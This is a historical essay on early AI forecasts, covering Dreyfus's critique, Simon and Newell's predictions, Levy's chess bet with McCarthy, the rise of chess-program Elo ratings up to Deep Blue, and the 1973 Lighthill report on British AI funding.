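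Mac Hack's win over Hubert Dreyfus did not refute his main argument, that success at formal tasks gives little reason to expect success at unstructured ones. Deep Blue later beat the world chess champion without being able to understand a sentence like "The box was in the pen". One win over an amateur also did not show that Mac Hack had anything like a master's ability to notice the important part of the board.

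Bar-Hillel also played Mac Hack. Papert had praised the program at the 1967 conference the day before Bar-Hillel spoke, so after giving his chess example, Bar-Hillel added to his prepared remarks that he seemed to have been proved wrong. According to Forbes, he then went to MIT to see for himself. The program moved within a second or so while the game followed standard openings. On the tenth move he deliberately played something unusual, and after about a minute and a half the program made a terrible mistake. The mistake suited his argument, but one blunder is weak evidence about a program that had also played respectably in tournaments.

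Dreyfus's loss to Mac Hack weakened his claim that the field had stagnated. He had written that the only improvement in nine years was that machines now played badly on a full board instead of a small one. Papert used Mac Hack to challenge his conclusion that the limit of what computers could do "is near". If Mac Hack was significant progress, Dreyfus had misjudged the limit. If it was not, the limit might be above the level of most human players, in which case it gave no reason to call AI researchers deluded.

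### Where Dreyfus overstated his case

Dreyfus's weakest claims were his own forecasts. Partway through the report, he wrote that the lack of progress suggested the boundary "may be near", and that only experiments could show how far faster machines and better programs would go. Twenty pages later, having added philosophical arguments but little new experimental evidence, he wrote that "the boundary is near". Much as Simon and Newell had done when results were good, he was extrapolating from a few years of poor results.

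Dreyfus also paid too little attention to computing capacity. Papert complained that he never considered whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might succeed where the small machines of the 1950s had failed, which was the right question to ask about chess.

Dreyfus's contrast between checkers and chess had the same defect. He believed that a computer could examine every possibility in checkers up to 20 moves deep. But with about seven legal moves per position, Papert's rough figure, searching to that depth means checking about 8 × 10^16 lines of play. At a million lines a second, this would take about 2,500 years. Checkers has a smaller game tree than chess, but in 1965 no computer could search either one completely, so the two games differed in degree.

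He was also wrong that a new type of computer was needed. Programs on digital computers now translate, converse and correctly interpret sentences like the one about the pen. They learned to do so from huge amounts of text, without anyone listing the relevant facts. This partly supports his objection to explicit rules, and it supports Bar-Hillel's view that only machines able to learn in a sophisticated sense could translate well.

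Dreyfus repeated the mistake in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), a later edition of his book, where he wrote that the dream of AI was ending. He was thinking mainly of programs built from rules and facts, and he was largely right about those.

### How the predictions turned out

In 1965 Dreyfus hoped that AI researchers would meet in November 1967 to compare Simon's predictions with the results. He wrote in his 1972 book that the anniversary had passed unnoticed.

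| Prediction | November 1967 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess champion | Failed | Came true in 1997 |
| Important new theorem | Failed | Came true in 1996 on a generous reading, and by 2026 on a strict one |
| Music that critics value | No general acceptance by critics | No clear date |
| Psychology as programs | Failed | Partly true since about the late 1970s |

Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, almost 30 years after the deadline. It never held the official title, but most people would take the prediction to mean beating the champion in a match.

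Before 1967, Herbert Gelernter's geometry program came closest to fulfilling Simon and Newell's prediction about theorems, when it proved that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The cybernetician W. R. Ashby praised the proof as one that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus found that Pappus had given it in about AD 300. In 1960 Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but that forecast also failed.

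The earliest fair date for the fulfilment of the theorem prediction is probably 1996, when EQP, a theorem-proving program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s. Anyone who thinks that result too specialised to count as important can choose from several in 2026. On 2 December Anthropic posted a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026) reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* Mathematicians had wanted to know for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. An internal Anthropic model found the argument that the answer is no.

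Another 2026 result is in operations research, the field of Simon's original audience. Linear programming, a basic tool of that field, finds the best plan under a set of limits. Sophie Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026) describes AI solutions from OpenAI to what she calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One is to find an algorithm for linear programming whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have.

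The music prediction is hard to score because Simon and Newell did not say which critics, or how many, had to agree that a computer's music had value. If one competent judge was enough, the ILLIAC computer had nearly met the standard before they made the prediction. In the 1980s and 1990s, David Cope's program Experiments in Musical Intelligence wrote imitations of Bach and Chopin that some listeners mistook for the composers' own work, but that is a different test from persuading critics that a new work has value.

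**Psychology.** Gigerenzer and Goldstein examined the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, where they might have expected early enthusiasm. They found few papers on computer simulation in the 1960s, and as late as 1969 the centre was running no simulations of thought. Its computer was in use for about 83 hours a week in 1965–66, and 56 of them went to debugging and maintenance. Simon could offer research money from about 1961, but even in his own department most of the younger psychologists he approached were not interested.

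Attitudes changed after personal computers reached laboratories in the late 1970s. Psychologists who study thinking now commonly describe it as information processing, which may satisfy the looser half of the prediction, about "qualitative statements". But much of psychology is about other subjects, and most of its theories are not programs.

### The right event at the wrong time

Simon never accepted that he had been wrong. In 1998, the computer scientist William Rapaport asked him where he had published the chess prediction. In his emailed reply, Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in an equivalent position he would make them again, for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998).

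Simon deserves some credit for saying in 1957 that a computer could become chess champion. That was a claim about what machines could do, and on this point he was closer to the truth than Dreyfus was in 1965. A critic writing about Dreyfus's book in The New York Review of Books doubted that old, over-optimistic chess forecasts mattered much, which is reasonable if the question is whether machines could ever play well.

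Simon's predictions were useful because he gave a deadline of ten years. Someone who believed them could have planned research or spending for a world in which machines would soon make managers' decisions. It took about 40 years, not ten, for a computer to beat the world chess champion. Without a deadline, the chess forecast would have been correct, but no one in 1957 could have used it to plan.

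Simon's reasons did not hold up well either. He expected progress to come from heuristics that resembled human thought, but Deep Blue owed most of its strength to fast search. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, McCarthy, who had helped found the field, was rather dismissive of the victory. EQP also succeeded largely by searching quickly through a vast number of equations. If the Robbins conjecture counts as important, the chess and theorem predictions came true within a year of each other, and cheap computing probably explains both. If it does not, they came true up to 29 years apart, and the chess victory was a poor sign that an important theorem would soon follow.

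## Levy's bet and the measured rise of chess programs, 1968 to 1997

In August 1968, nine months after Simon and Newell's deadline passed, John McCarthy made his own ten-year chess forecast, and David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, bet against it. Levy tells the story in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006). He was in Edinburgh for an annual workshop held by Donald Michie, a leading British AI researcher. At a party one evening, Levy beat McCarthy in a friendly game, and McCarthy replied that within ten years a program would be able to beat Levy.

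Levy thought this was nonsense. A few weeks earlier he had easily beaten a program by Alan Kotok, which McCarthy had backed in an earlier match against a Soviet program, according to *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991). Levy offered to bet £500, or $1,250 according to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982). He was earning £895 a year and did not expect McCarthy to accept. McCarthy called across to Michie, who asked for half of the bet.

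They shook hands on it and never wrote the terms down. Levy would win if no program had beaten him by the end of August 1978. About a year later Seymour Papert, who had arranged Dreyfus's game against Mac Hack, told Levy he would bet on five years instead of ten. Levy said that would be unfair to Papert and let him join for £250 on the original terms. Ed Kozdrowicki, who co-wrote the chess program COKO, also put in £250. In about 1974 Michie doubled his share to £500, which brought the total to £1,250. He also made a side bet that the winning program would be one he had helped to develop.

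Levy had grown more confident too. In 1973 he wrote that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* quotes his longer-range forecast from the same year. He doubted that any program would become an International Master, the rank below grandmaster, before the end of the century, and thought an electronic world champion "belongs only in the pages of a science fiction book".

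### The match of 1978

For most of the ten years, Levy saw no point in a formal challenge match because he thought no program was good enough. The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes him as saying he changed his mind in 1977, when a program from Northwestern University began to do well. He played its successor, Chess 4.7, in Toronto just before the deadline, while the program ran on a large Control Data computer in Minneapolis.

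Levy had a method for playing against machines. He first checked that the program had no short tactical trick, a sequence of three, five or perhaps seven moves that won material. Then he made quiet moves whose purpose would become clear only beyond the depth of the program's search. He overdid this in the first game and nearly lost, but drew. He won the next two. In the fourth he tried sharp, risky play to see what would happen, and the program beat him. He returned to his plan in the fifth game and won, taking the match 3.5 to 1.5 with one game unplayed.

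McCarthy sent a cheque and a friendly letter. According to Levy, McCarthy wrote that he did not mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy. Progress had instead come from brute force, which means searching enormous numbers of positions with little knowledge of chess. McCarthy had therefore forecast both that a program would beat Levy and that the program would be intelligent, but the terms of the bet covered only the first.

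Levy soon made another bet, for $1,000 over five years, with the computer scientist Dan McCracken. He won it in 1984 by beating Cray Blitz, the computer world champion, 4–0, though he thought one game might have been a forfeit after a hardware fault. By then he could see serious progress and made no more bets. He and the magazine *Omni* offered a $5,000 prize to the first team whose program beat him. Deep Thought did so in London in December 1989, winning 4–0, exactly the score Levy had predicted.

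McCarthy expected a program to beat Levy within ten years, but it took 21. That figure slightly understates his error, because Levy had retired from competitive chess in 1978 and was out of practice, although Levy thought Deep Thought was stronger than he had ever been. Levy's narrow claim of 1973 held, since no program had beaten him in a match by August 1988, but his broader claims were far too cautious. In 1988 a program reached the rating that an International Master needs, at least 12 years before he thought likely, and in 1997 a program beat the world champion, which he had called science fiction.

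### How Elo ratings work

In 1968 Levy and McCarthy were both judging by impression. Later forecasters had numbers, because organisers entered programs in tournaments and chess federations rated the results. The Elo rating is a number for playing strength, and the difference between two ratings predicts the score between the players. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, then A's expected score per game is:

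expected score = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Two equal players expect half a point each. After a game or tournament, a player's rating rises if they scored more than expected and falls if they scored less. Regan writes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that federations choose the size of the adjustment, and that the international federation moves beginners' ratings four times as fast as those of players who have ever reached 2,400.

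Levy recalled that his international rating in 1978 was between 2,360 and 2,370, and he thought Chess 4.7 was at least 200 points weaker. If he was rated 2,365 and the program 2,165, the Elo formula gives him an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−200/400)), or about 0.76 points per game. That comes to 3.8 points in five games, and he scored 3.5. The table shows how his expected score changes with the program's rating.

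| Assumed rating of Chess 4.7 | Levy's lead | Expected score per game | Expected score in five games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,365 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 2,218 | 147 | 0.70 | 3.5 |
| 2,165 | 200 | 0.76 | 3.8 |
| 2,000 | 365 | 0.89 | 4.5 |

The actual result best fits a lead of 147 points. Levy believed the true gap was larger because he had thrown away the fourth game. He thought he could have won by 3.5 to 0.5 if he had been careful, which would imply a lead of about 340 points. One reckless game moves the estimate by almost 200 points, which is a good reason not to rate a program on five games. Regan later rated both players by comparing every move with the choices of a strong modern program. He put Levy at 2,280 and Chess 4.7 at 2,120, each with a margin of error of more than 400 points.

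Under the formula, a 400-point lead gives expected scores in the ratio of ten to one, and an 800-point lead gives a hundred to one. Each equal step in rating multiplies this ratio by the same factor, so a straight line on a chart of ratings over time represents exponential growth in the stronger player's odds.

### The trend in ratings

The best programs' ratings rose for four decades:

| Year | Program | Approximate rating |
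|---|---|---|
| 1956 | The earliest programs | 800 |
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | 2,165 at most, by Levy's estimate |
| 1983 | Belle | 2,200 (US master) |
| 1988 | Hitech | 2,400 |
| 1988–89 | Deep Thought | 2,552 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | More than 2,700 |

The table's general slope is much more reliable than any single entry. The first and last figures come from Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, and imply an average gain of about 46 points a year, but the 1956 figure can only be a guess, since nobody rated those programs. The table also mixes rating systems, and Levy reckoned that American ratings ran about 150 points higher than international ones. Ratings vary even for a single machine. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, credits Deep Thought with more than 2,650 on the American scale over 25 consecutive games, about 100 points above the figure in the table.

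Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at MIT, had offered prizes for three milestones in computer chess. According to Marsland, Belle's makers received $5,000 in 1983 for reaching master level, and Deep Thought's makers received $10,000 in 1989 for passing a rating of 2,500. The third prize was $100,000 for a program that beat the world champion.

### What an extra ply was worth

Ken Thompson, who built Belle with Joe Condon at Bell Laboratories, wanted to know how much of a program's strength came from searching deeper. Belle suited the question because its special circuits generated and scored moves very quickly. Thompson played Belle against itself, with one copy searching a ply deeper than the other. The copies were otherwise identical, so the score measured the value of the extra ply. If the deeper copy scored 15 out of 20, for example, its rating under the Elo formula would be 191 points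 higher.

*A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) collected the results of this and later experiments. In Thompson's first experiment, from 1982, copies of Belle searching three to eight plies played 100 games, and each additional ply added an average of 246 rating points. In his second, with Condon, versions searching four to nine plies all played one another for a total of 300 games, and the average gain was 217 points per ply. Other researchers measured gains of between 195 and 232 points per ply in their own programs. These results are close to the 200 points per ply that Hsu and colleagues used in their 1990 forecast.

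A forecaster would most want to know whether the gain shrinks as the search gets deeper, and the early experiments were too small to show it. Each of Thompson's matches had only 20 games. With a score of 15 to 5, Heinz's method gives a 95 per cent range for the deeper copy's real advantage that runs from about 40 rating points to 480. A gain that fell by half between the fourth ply and the ninth could easily have gone unnoticed. Heinz concluded that a test needs at least 1,000 games per match, and ran one with Fritz 6, a strong commercial program. Haworth (2002) gives the results from matches of 3,000 games:

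| Depths compared, in plies | Rating gain from the extra ply |
|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 134 |
| 10 against 9 | 115 |
| 11 against 10 | 92 |
| 12 against 11 | 84 |

The gain shrinks to about half over this range, but that evidence came three years after Deep Blue's victory. In the 1980s, forecasters had a figure of roughly 200 points but no sound way to tell how long it would last.

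### Why exponential hardware gave a steady rise

Ensmenger writes that the performance of minimax "scales linearly with processing power". The experiments do not support this if performance means rating. Since each extra ply takes about six times as much computation, a machine that gains 200 points per ply has to become 36 times as fast to gain 400 points and 216 times as fast to gain 600. Rating therefore rises with the logarithm of speed:

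rating gain = 200 × log(speed-up)/log(6)

By this formula, doubling the speed adds about 77 points, whatever the starting speed. Going from one million positions a second to two million adds as many points as going from 100 million to 200 million. If rating rose in proportion to speed, the second step would add a hundred times as many points as the first.

Computer speed was also growing exponentially, which offset the exponential growth in the computing needed to search deeper. If speed doubles every two years, a program gains one ply about every five years, which at 200 points a ply is about 39 points a year. That is close to the slope of the ratings. Ensmenger is right that each new generation of hardware made chess programs measurably better, which few researchers in other branches of AI could say of their work. But the improvement was linear in time, and sustaining it took exponentially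 more computing.

As a rough check, Moravec estimated that programs in 1997 could explore ten million times as many lines of play as in 1956. That is a little over 23 doublings, so a rise of 1,900 points works out to about 82 points per doubling. The closeness of this figure to 77 means little, because programmers had also improved the search, the opening libraries and the scoring formulas over the same period. Two experiments in Heinz's list varied speed or thinking time directly and found larger gains, of 109 and 156 points per doubling, but researchers have not settled how well differences between copies of one program carry over to other opponents.

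This explanation gave forecasters a reason to expect the trend to continue, as long as chips kept getting faster and plies kept their value. They could check chip speeds every year, but they couldn't be sure a ply would keep its value, because the rules of chess don't fix it. In about 2015 *The New Chess World Champion* put the gain at closer to 30 points per doubling, down from 50 a decade earlier.

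### Forecasts of a machine champion

Experts disagreed widely even when they had the ratings. In 1984 the Association for Computing Machinery, which ran the main American computer chess championship, held a panel in San Francisco on when a computer would become the best player in the world. Monty Newborn, who had founded the championship, said five years. Tony Scherzer and Robert Hyatt, who had both written leading programs, said about the end of the century. Thompson said only that it was inevitable. Marsland, who recorded these answers, told the panel "never, or not until the limits on human skill are known". He also reported a general feeling that a realistic challenge would come in the first quarter of the 21st century, which turned out to be too late.

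The same split appeared in 1990 between teams with roots at Carnegie Mellon. Hans Berliner's group, which had built Hitech, ran over a thousand games between versions of its programs. Regan quotes the group's conclusion that deeper search without more chess knowledge would "not in any foreseeable time" produce a world champion. Hsu and colleagues looked at similar evidence that year and made their hopeful forecast for 1992.

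Regan judges that Deep Blue fell between the two projections. Berliner's group had attached a condition that only partly applied to Deep Blue, because IBM's team added chess knowledge as well as speed. Asked in Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* in 1996 why the forecast by Hsu's team had failed, Murray Campbell answered that readers had misinterpreted a graph, and that the team's earlier article had included the condition "if present trends continue". His colleague C. J. Tan said the project had taken longer than expected. Tan's answer explains more, because the team had treated its own construction schedule as part of the trend.

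Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who wrote about the future of computing, used a simpler method. He compared the best program with the champion and projected when the gap would close. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he predicted that a computer would be world champion by the end of the decade. Kurzweil (1993), in *The virtual book revisited*, explained that the leading program was then rated 2,400 and the champion 2,800. At 40 points a year, the 400-point gap would close in ten years. His starting point was out of date, since Deep Thought had already passed 2,500, so his forecast was a little slow. He later gave his date as 1998.

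*Computer Chess*, an article published in Dr. Dobb's in about 1993, made the most explicit extrapolation. It fitted one straight line to the ratings of chess programs, which rose 40 points a year, and another to those of human champions, which rose two points a year. The lines crossed in 1997 at a rating of about 2,820. The article then set this date aside and suggested that the win might come in 1994, because IBM's team was planning a machine with 1,000 processors. The trend lines had given the correct year, so adjusting for IBM's plans made the forecast less accurate.

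That success was partly luck. The fitted line put the best program at about 2,660 in 1993, but the article gave its rating as a little over 2,550. From there, a program gaining 38 points a year on the champion would have caught up in about 2000. A fair forecast from the trend in 1993 was therefore between 1997 and 2000, which was still a good forecast.

Others were much more doubtful, even at that late stage. *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991) describes a 1991 conference panel where Jonathan Schaeffer said that the usual methods would fail to beat the champion in a match "for a long time to come". He said a program would not understand some positions even if it ran a thousand times faster. Marsland, who had previously said "never", now expected a program to defeat the champion over 12 games within 25 years. Yet a year earlier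 Schaeffer and Marsland had written, in the foreword to a book they edited, that beating Kasparov might take only "a few years". In the same book's preface, Thompson (1990) called the goal "in sight".

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Error against 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 1984 | 1989 | 8 years too early |
| Scherzer and Hyatt | 1984 | About 2000 | 3 years too late |
| Hsu and colleagues | 1990 | Perhaps 1992 | 5 years too early |
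| Kurzweil | 1990 | By the end of the decade | Correct as a deadline |
| Marsland | 1991 | By 2016, over 12 games | Up to 19 years too late |
| Dr. Dobb's, fitted lines | About 1993 | 1997 | None |
| Dr. Dobb's, with IBM's plans | About 1993 | Perhaps 1994 | 3 years too early |

The table leaves out Thompson's "eventually" and Schaeffer's "long time" because neither gives a date to score. Schaeffer was right that there were positions programs could not understand, and Levy had won his bet in 1978 by steering games toward them. This observation led to a poor forecast because a program can win a match without understanding every position, as long as it reaches enough positions where deep calculation decides the game.

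### Deep Blue

The version of Deep Thought that lost to Kasparov in 1989 examined more than two million positions a second, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Hsu and Campbell put the gap between the players at about 350 rating points, which gives the weaker side an expected score of about a quarter of a point in two games. Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov, in 1996, by four points to two. In the rematch of May 1997, it won two games, lost one and drew three. By then it examined about 200 million positions a second, about a hundred times as many as Deep Thought had in 1989.

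By the rule of 200 points per ply, a hundredfold gain in speed should have added a little over 500 points. Deep Blue's score of 3.5 to 2.5 corresponds to a lead of 58 points over Kasparov. If the earlier gap was 350 points, Deep Blue had gained about 410 points on him, or about 160 per ply. That suggests an extra ply was worth less than before but still added considerable strength. The estimate is rough, and some of the gain came from better chess knowledge.

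The match left open whether Deep Blue was the stronger player. Before the result was known, IBM's chief executive, Louis Gerstner, called the contest "the world's best chess player vs. Garry Kasparov" (reprinted in the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid*, 1997). Levy (1997), reviewing two decades of predictions, more cautiously placed Deep Blue among the top four players in the world, alongside Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand. Regan's analysis of the moves suggests that Kasparov played well below his usual standard. But the same method rates Deep Blue above Kasparov in their 1996 match, which Deep Blue lost, so the method is a weak guide to who should have won.

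How well the forecasters did depends partly on which milestone counts. A machine first beat the champion in a match in 1997, but a later date is more defensible for when machines became clearly better than the best humans. Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, drew an eight-game match with the program Deep Fritz in 2002 and lost to it 4–2 in 2006. In 2005 another program, Hydra, took 5.5 points out of six from Michael Adams, a leading grandmaster. By this stricter test, Scherzer and Hyatt were a few years too early instead of three years too late, and Marsland's forecast of 25 years looks much less pessimistic.

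### Chess strength and other tasks

The rating trend was a good basis for predicting how well programs would play chess. Some of the same people also drew conclusions from it about other tasks. Levy (1984), in *The intelligent gamer*, wrote that a program able to outthink a strong chess player would bring people closer to "a totally artificial intellect". Marsland argued in 1991 that the success of brute force showed that many creative activities come down to computation, and that computers would therefore make major contributions to music and writing. Computers did learn to write, but nobody could have predicted when from chess ratings.

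The Dr. Dobb's article, which had judged the chess trend so well, said a win would mean "Sadly, not much" for the rest of AI. It suggested that the method might help someone build a machine for Go or checkers but would not carry over to robotics or expert systems. Even the hope for Go was premature. *The New Chess World Champion* noted that the best human Go players were still ahead of the machines almost 18 years after Deep Blue's win. Go, like chess, is a board game with exact rules and no hidden information, yet a forecaster with full knowledge of chess ratings would still have been wrong about when machines would overtake the best Go players.

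Even if Ensmenger is right that chess taught AI researchers little theory, it had an advantage for forecasting that was hard to reproduce elsewhere, because people and machines could be rated on the same scale. The Dr. Dobb's article listed speech and language, robotics and common-sense reasoning as the next great challenges, and pointed out that none of them had such a scale. Forecasters in those fields would first have had to decide what to measure.

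## The Lighthill report and British AI funding, 1971 to 1983

In 1972, four years into Levy's ten-year bet, the mathematician James Lighthill cited the weakness of chess programs as evidence against general-purpose AI. He was writing for the Science Research Council (SRC), the main funder of science in British universities. Applications for AI grants were increasing and the council wanted an outsider's opinion, so its chairman, Brian Flowers, had written to Lighthill in September 1971. Lighthill was Lucasian Professor of Applied Mathematics at Cambridge, famous for his work on fluid flow, and had no background in AI. The historian Jon Agar found in *What is science for?* (2020) that Lighthill charged for 39 days' work at £12.60 a day.

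Lighthill finished his survey in July 1972. The SRC published it early the next year with comments from four other scientists, in a collection now known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He sorted AI research into three categories:

| Category | Purpose | Examples | Lighthill's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: advanced automation | Replace people at particular tasks | Reading print, translation, chemical analysis | Respectable progress, but less than people had hoped |
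| B: building robots, as a bridge between A and C | Imitate human abilities in a restricted setting | Chess, stacking blocks, hand-eye machines | Deeply discouraging |
| C: computer studies of the central nervous system | Explain how brains and minds work | Models of vision, memory and language | Respectable progress, but less than people had hoped |

Lighthill used "robot" to mean any automatic device that imitates human abilities without taking over useful work, so a chess program counted as one. He thought category A belonged with engineering, and category C with biology and psychology. Only category B connected them, so the case for treating AI as a single field depended on it. He judged that this bridge "is not succeeding".

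### The argument from the combinatorial explosion

Lighthill singled out one general cause of the field's disappointments, the failure of researchers to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. A general-purpose program would need a large store of knowledge, and the number of ways to combine the items grows explosively as the store gets larger. If a program can choose among ten actions at each step of a plan, there are a million possible six-step plans. If it knows enough to choose among 100 actions, there are a trillion. A computer 100 times as fast could plan two steps further ahead in the first case, but only one in the second.

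Lighthill's clearest example of the combinatorial explosion was theorem-proving. In the 1950s and early 1960s, researchers had hoped that computers could prove theorems by following general procedures from mathematical logic, but the explosion quickly cancelled out the advantage of faster machines. Programs did better with heuristics, a word Lighthill used in an unusual sense to mean a large body of knowledge taken from human experience of the problem. He praised DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of chemical compounds from mass-spectrometer readings, and attributed its success to its makers' very detailed study of that one subject.

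Lighthill concluded that a program had too many possibilities to search unless people gave it specialised knowledge of the problem. With that knowledge it could work, but only on the problem it was written for, and its intelligence had come from people. The general-purpose program that AI researchers wanted therefore seemed "as remote as ever".

SHRDLU, a program written by Terry Winograd of MIT, had recently made some researchers more hopeful. It could converse in English about blocks on a simulated table top, carry out commands and ask about ambiguous ones. Lighthill admired it, but noted that a large computer could only just manage a slow conversation about this tiny world. He expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent anyone from extending the method to much wider subjects.

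### What he said about chess and about forecasts

Chess takes up only three paragraphs of the 21-page survey, but Lighthill offered it as a way to decide between his view and the optimists'. He thought it a good test partly because chess is complicated enough that a computer's speed need not outweigh a person's ability to recognise patterns, adapt and learn. His other reason was that programmers had had considerable resources, since computer manufacturers wanted a spectacular win to help sell their machines.

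Lighthill found the results of 25 years of work on computer chess discouraging. The best programs played like "county club players in England", and masters beat them easily. He thought it more important that all the progress had come from heuristics. Programmers had put human knowledge of chess into the evaluation function, and the computer mainly added speed in looking a few moves ahead. "The intelligence contribution is human," he wrote. He added that learning programs were not thought applicable to chess at the time.

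Lighthill's use of chess as a test of AI was unfair, because he counted weak play against AI but could have credited strong play to the programmers and the machine's speed. Like Simon and Newell, he also extrapolated from one task to others, but he took slow progress at chess as a sign that machines would not soon handle every kind of problem.

Most of Lighthill's evidence came from work other than chess, and his case would have been nearly as strong without the chess passage. He called machine translation the most notorious disappointment, said that large sums spent on recognizing ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted", and reported that robots had trouble coordinating hand and eye.

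Lighthill also wrote that people had entered the field around 1950, and even around 1960, with hopes that were far from fulfilled. Published predictions had gone further than those hopes, and their failure embarrassed researchers who had never believed them. He named no forecaster and did not mention Simon and Newell's chess prediction. The forecasts he described in detail were new and came from letters that "able and respected scientists" had sent him. The scientists thought an all-purpose intelligence with as much knowledge as a human was possible in the 1980s, and that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

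Lighthill acknowledged that it might be fairer to judge researchers by their achievements than by their early expectations. But because some people were still making "wild predictions", he thought it wise to check how earlier ones had turned out. This was a reasonable way for a funder to decide how far to trust the new forecasts, though it could not show whether the research was good.

### The published replies

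Stuart Sutherland, professor of experimental psychology at Sussex, wrote the longest reply to Lighthill. He said that B should stand for basic research, which aimed to discover which mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not brains used them or industry needed them. He thought the wilder forecasts were irrelevant to the merit of what researchers had achieved.

Sutherland thought the combinatorial explosion was Lighthill's only serious argument. Researchers had known about it for years, he wrote, and had developed heuristics to deal with it. He conceded that nobody knew how to make a program create its own heuristics. But he said nobody could yet know whether heuristics would cope with very large stores of knowledge, and that Lighthill's doubts seemed "almost an act of faith". This was a good objection, since Lighthill had shown that existing methods failed on large problems,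 but not that better ones would.

Sutherland judged much of British AI to be about seven years behind the three main American laboratories, and thought Britain had too few first-class researchers to make good use of a large sum such as £1 million immediately. He recommended sending young researchers to America, giving strong individuals five to seven years of support, and buying a PDP-10, an American computer.

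Roger Needham, of Cambridge's Computer Laboratory, broadly agreed with Lighthill. He argued that many of the programming ideas credited to AI had come from elsewhere, and called AI "a rather pernicious label" for a mixture of activities. But he thought it would be disastrous to conclude that AI deserved no support.

Christopher Longuet-Higgins worked in the same Edinburgh organisation as Donald Michie, but valued AI mainly for what it could reveal about human thought. In his reply he proposed the name "cognitive science" for such work. He also sympathised with Sutherland's idea of basic AI and saw a place for research on general problems. His reply was therefore more mixed than the Royal Society archivist Jon Bushell suggests in *Brain boxes* (2025), which describes him as firmly on Lighthill's side.

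Michie, who had founded AI research at Edinburgh and had a stake in the bet against Levy, compared robots to wind tunnels. Engineers use wind tunnels to test ideas in aerodynamics, which connects aircraft design with the study of birds. Michie thought a general theory of intelligence would likewise connect automation with the study of the brain, and that robots were equipment for testing that theory. He admitted the theory was still primitive.

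Michie also complained about how Lighthill gathered his evidence. Lighthill's list of about 50 sources included McCarthy and other leading Americans, but Michie said Lighthill had only read their work and had not asked for their opinions. Michie implied that Lighthill had visited Edinburgh without asking to see its experimental robots, a serious omission in a report that criticised robotics. Jim Howe writes in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007) that by 1973 the university's Freddy II robot could assemble objects from a heap of parts.

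### McCarthy's review and the television debate

McCarthy replied separately in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (1974). He thought Lighthill had left out AI's main scientific purpose, which was to study how to represent information and solve problems, regardless of the application or whether the solver was a person or a machine. He also disputed Lighthill's account of chess. Experiments had shown that programs usually erred by failing to examine an important line of play rather than by misjudging a final position, so the procedure for choosing which lines to search mattered more than the evaluation function.

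McCarthy wrote that he would be disappointed but not greatly surprised to lose his bet with Levy. He could see no way to set a date after which AI as a whole would count as a disappointment if programs had not reached master level.

McCarthy partly agreed with Lighthill about forecasts. Some researchers believed that a single scheme, such as Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, could handle any problem once it had the necessary knowledge. That belief led them to publish predictions with dates, and McCarthy wished they would express their hopes "in a more guarded form".

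In June 1973 Lighthill debated Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory at the Royal Institution in London for BBC television. The programme's listing, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, includes earlier predictions that by 2000 robots would compete with or even outstrip people over a wide range of activities.

In his notes for the debate, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), McCarthy repeated a Soviet colleague's comparison of chess to the fruit fly and planned to ask, "Would Lighthill advocate doing genetics on elephants?" He did not think amateur-level chess after 25 years was necessarily disappointing.

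The comparison with fruit flies justified studying chess only if researchers learned something general from it, and McCarthy thought they often did not. He wrote in his review that AI suffered from a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which somebody makes a computer do something new and reports only that it worked. His example was a newsletter that printed the games from the American computer chess championship without explaining why a program had missed the right move. Such reports were also of little use for forecasting progress at other tasks, which required knowing how the programs worked as well as which won.

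### Which of Lighthill's claims held up

Lighthill was right that exponential growth reduces the value of faster hardware. But hardware speed kept doubling for decades, and Deep Blue won in May 1997, two months before the end of the 25-year period that Lighthill's survey covered. He did not forecast when a machine would become champion, but he treated weak play in 1972 as an important sign of the field's prospects. Readers could learn little from that weak play, even about the future of chess.

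McCarthy misjudged chess too. He thought master-level play would probably require programs to recognise general patterns and "chess ideas", but the chess computer Belle became a master in 1983 mainly by searching very fast.

Lighthill's view of general intelligence was more accurate for the period it covered. He reported that people who studied the subject thought it unrealistic to expect, before the end of the 20th century, highly general systems that could learn from a large body of knowledge, and nobody had built one by 2000. Deep Blue also fitted his view that success came from specialised programs. The scientists who wrote to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s were decades too early.

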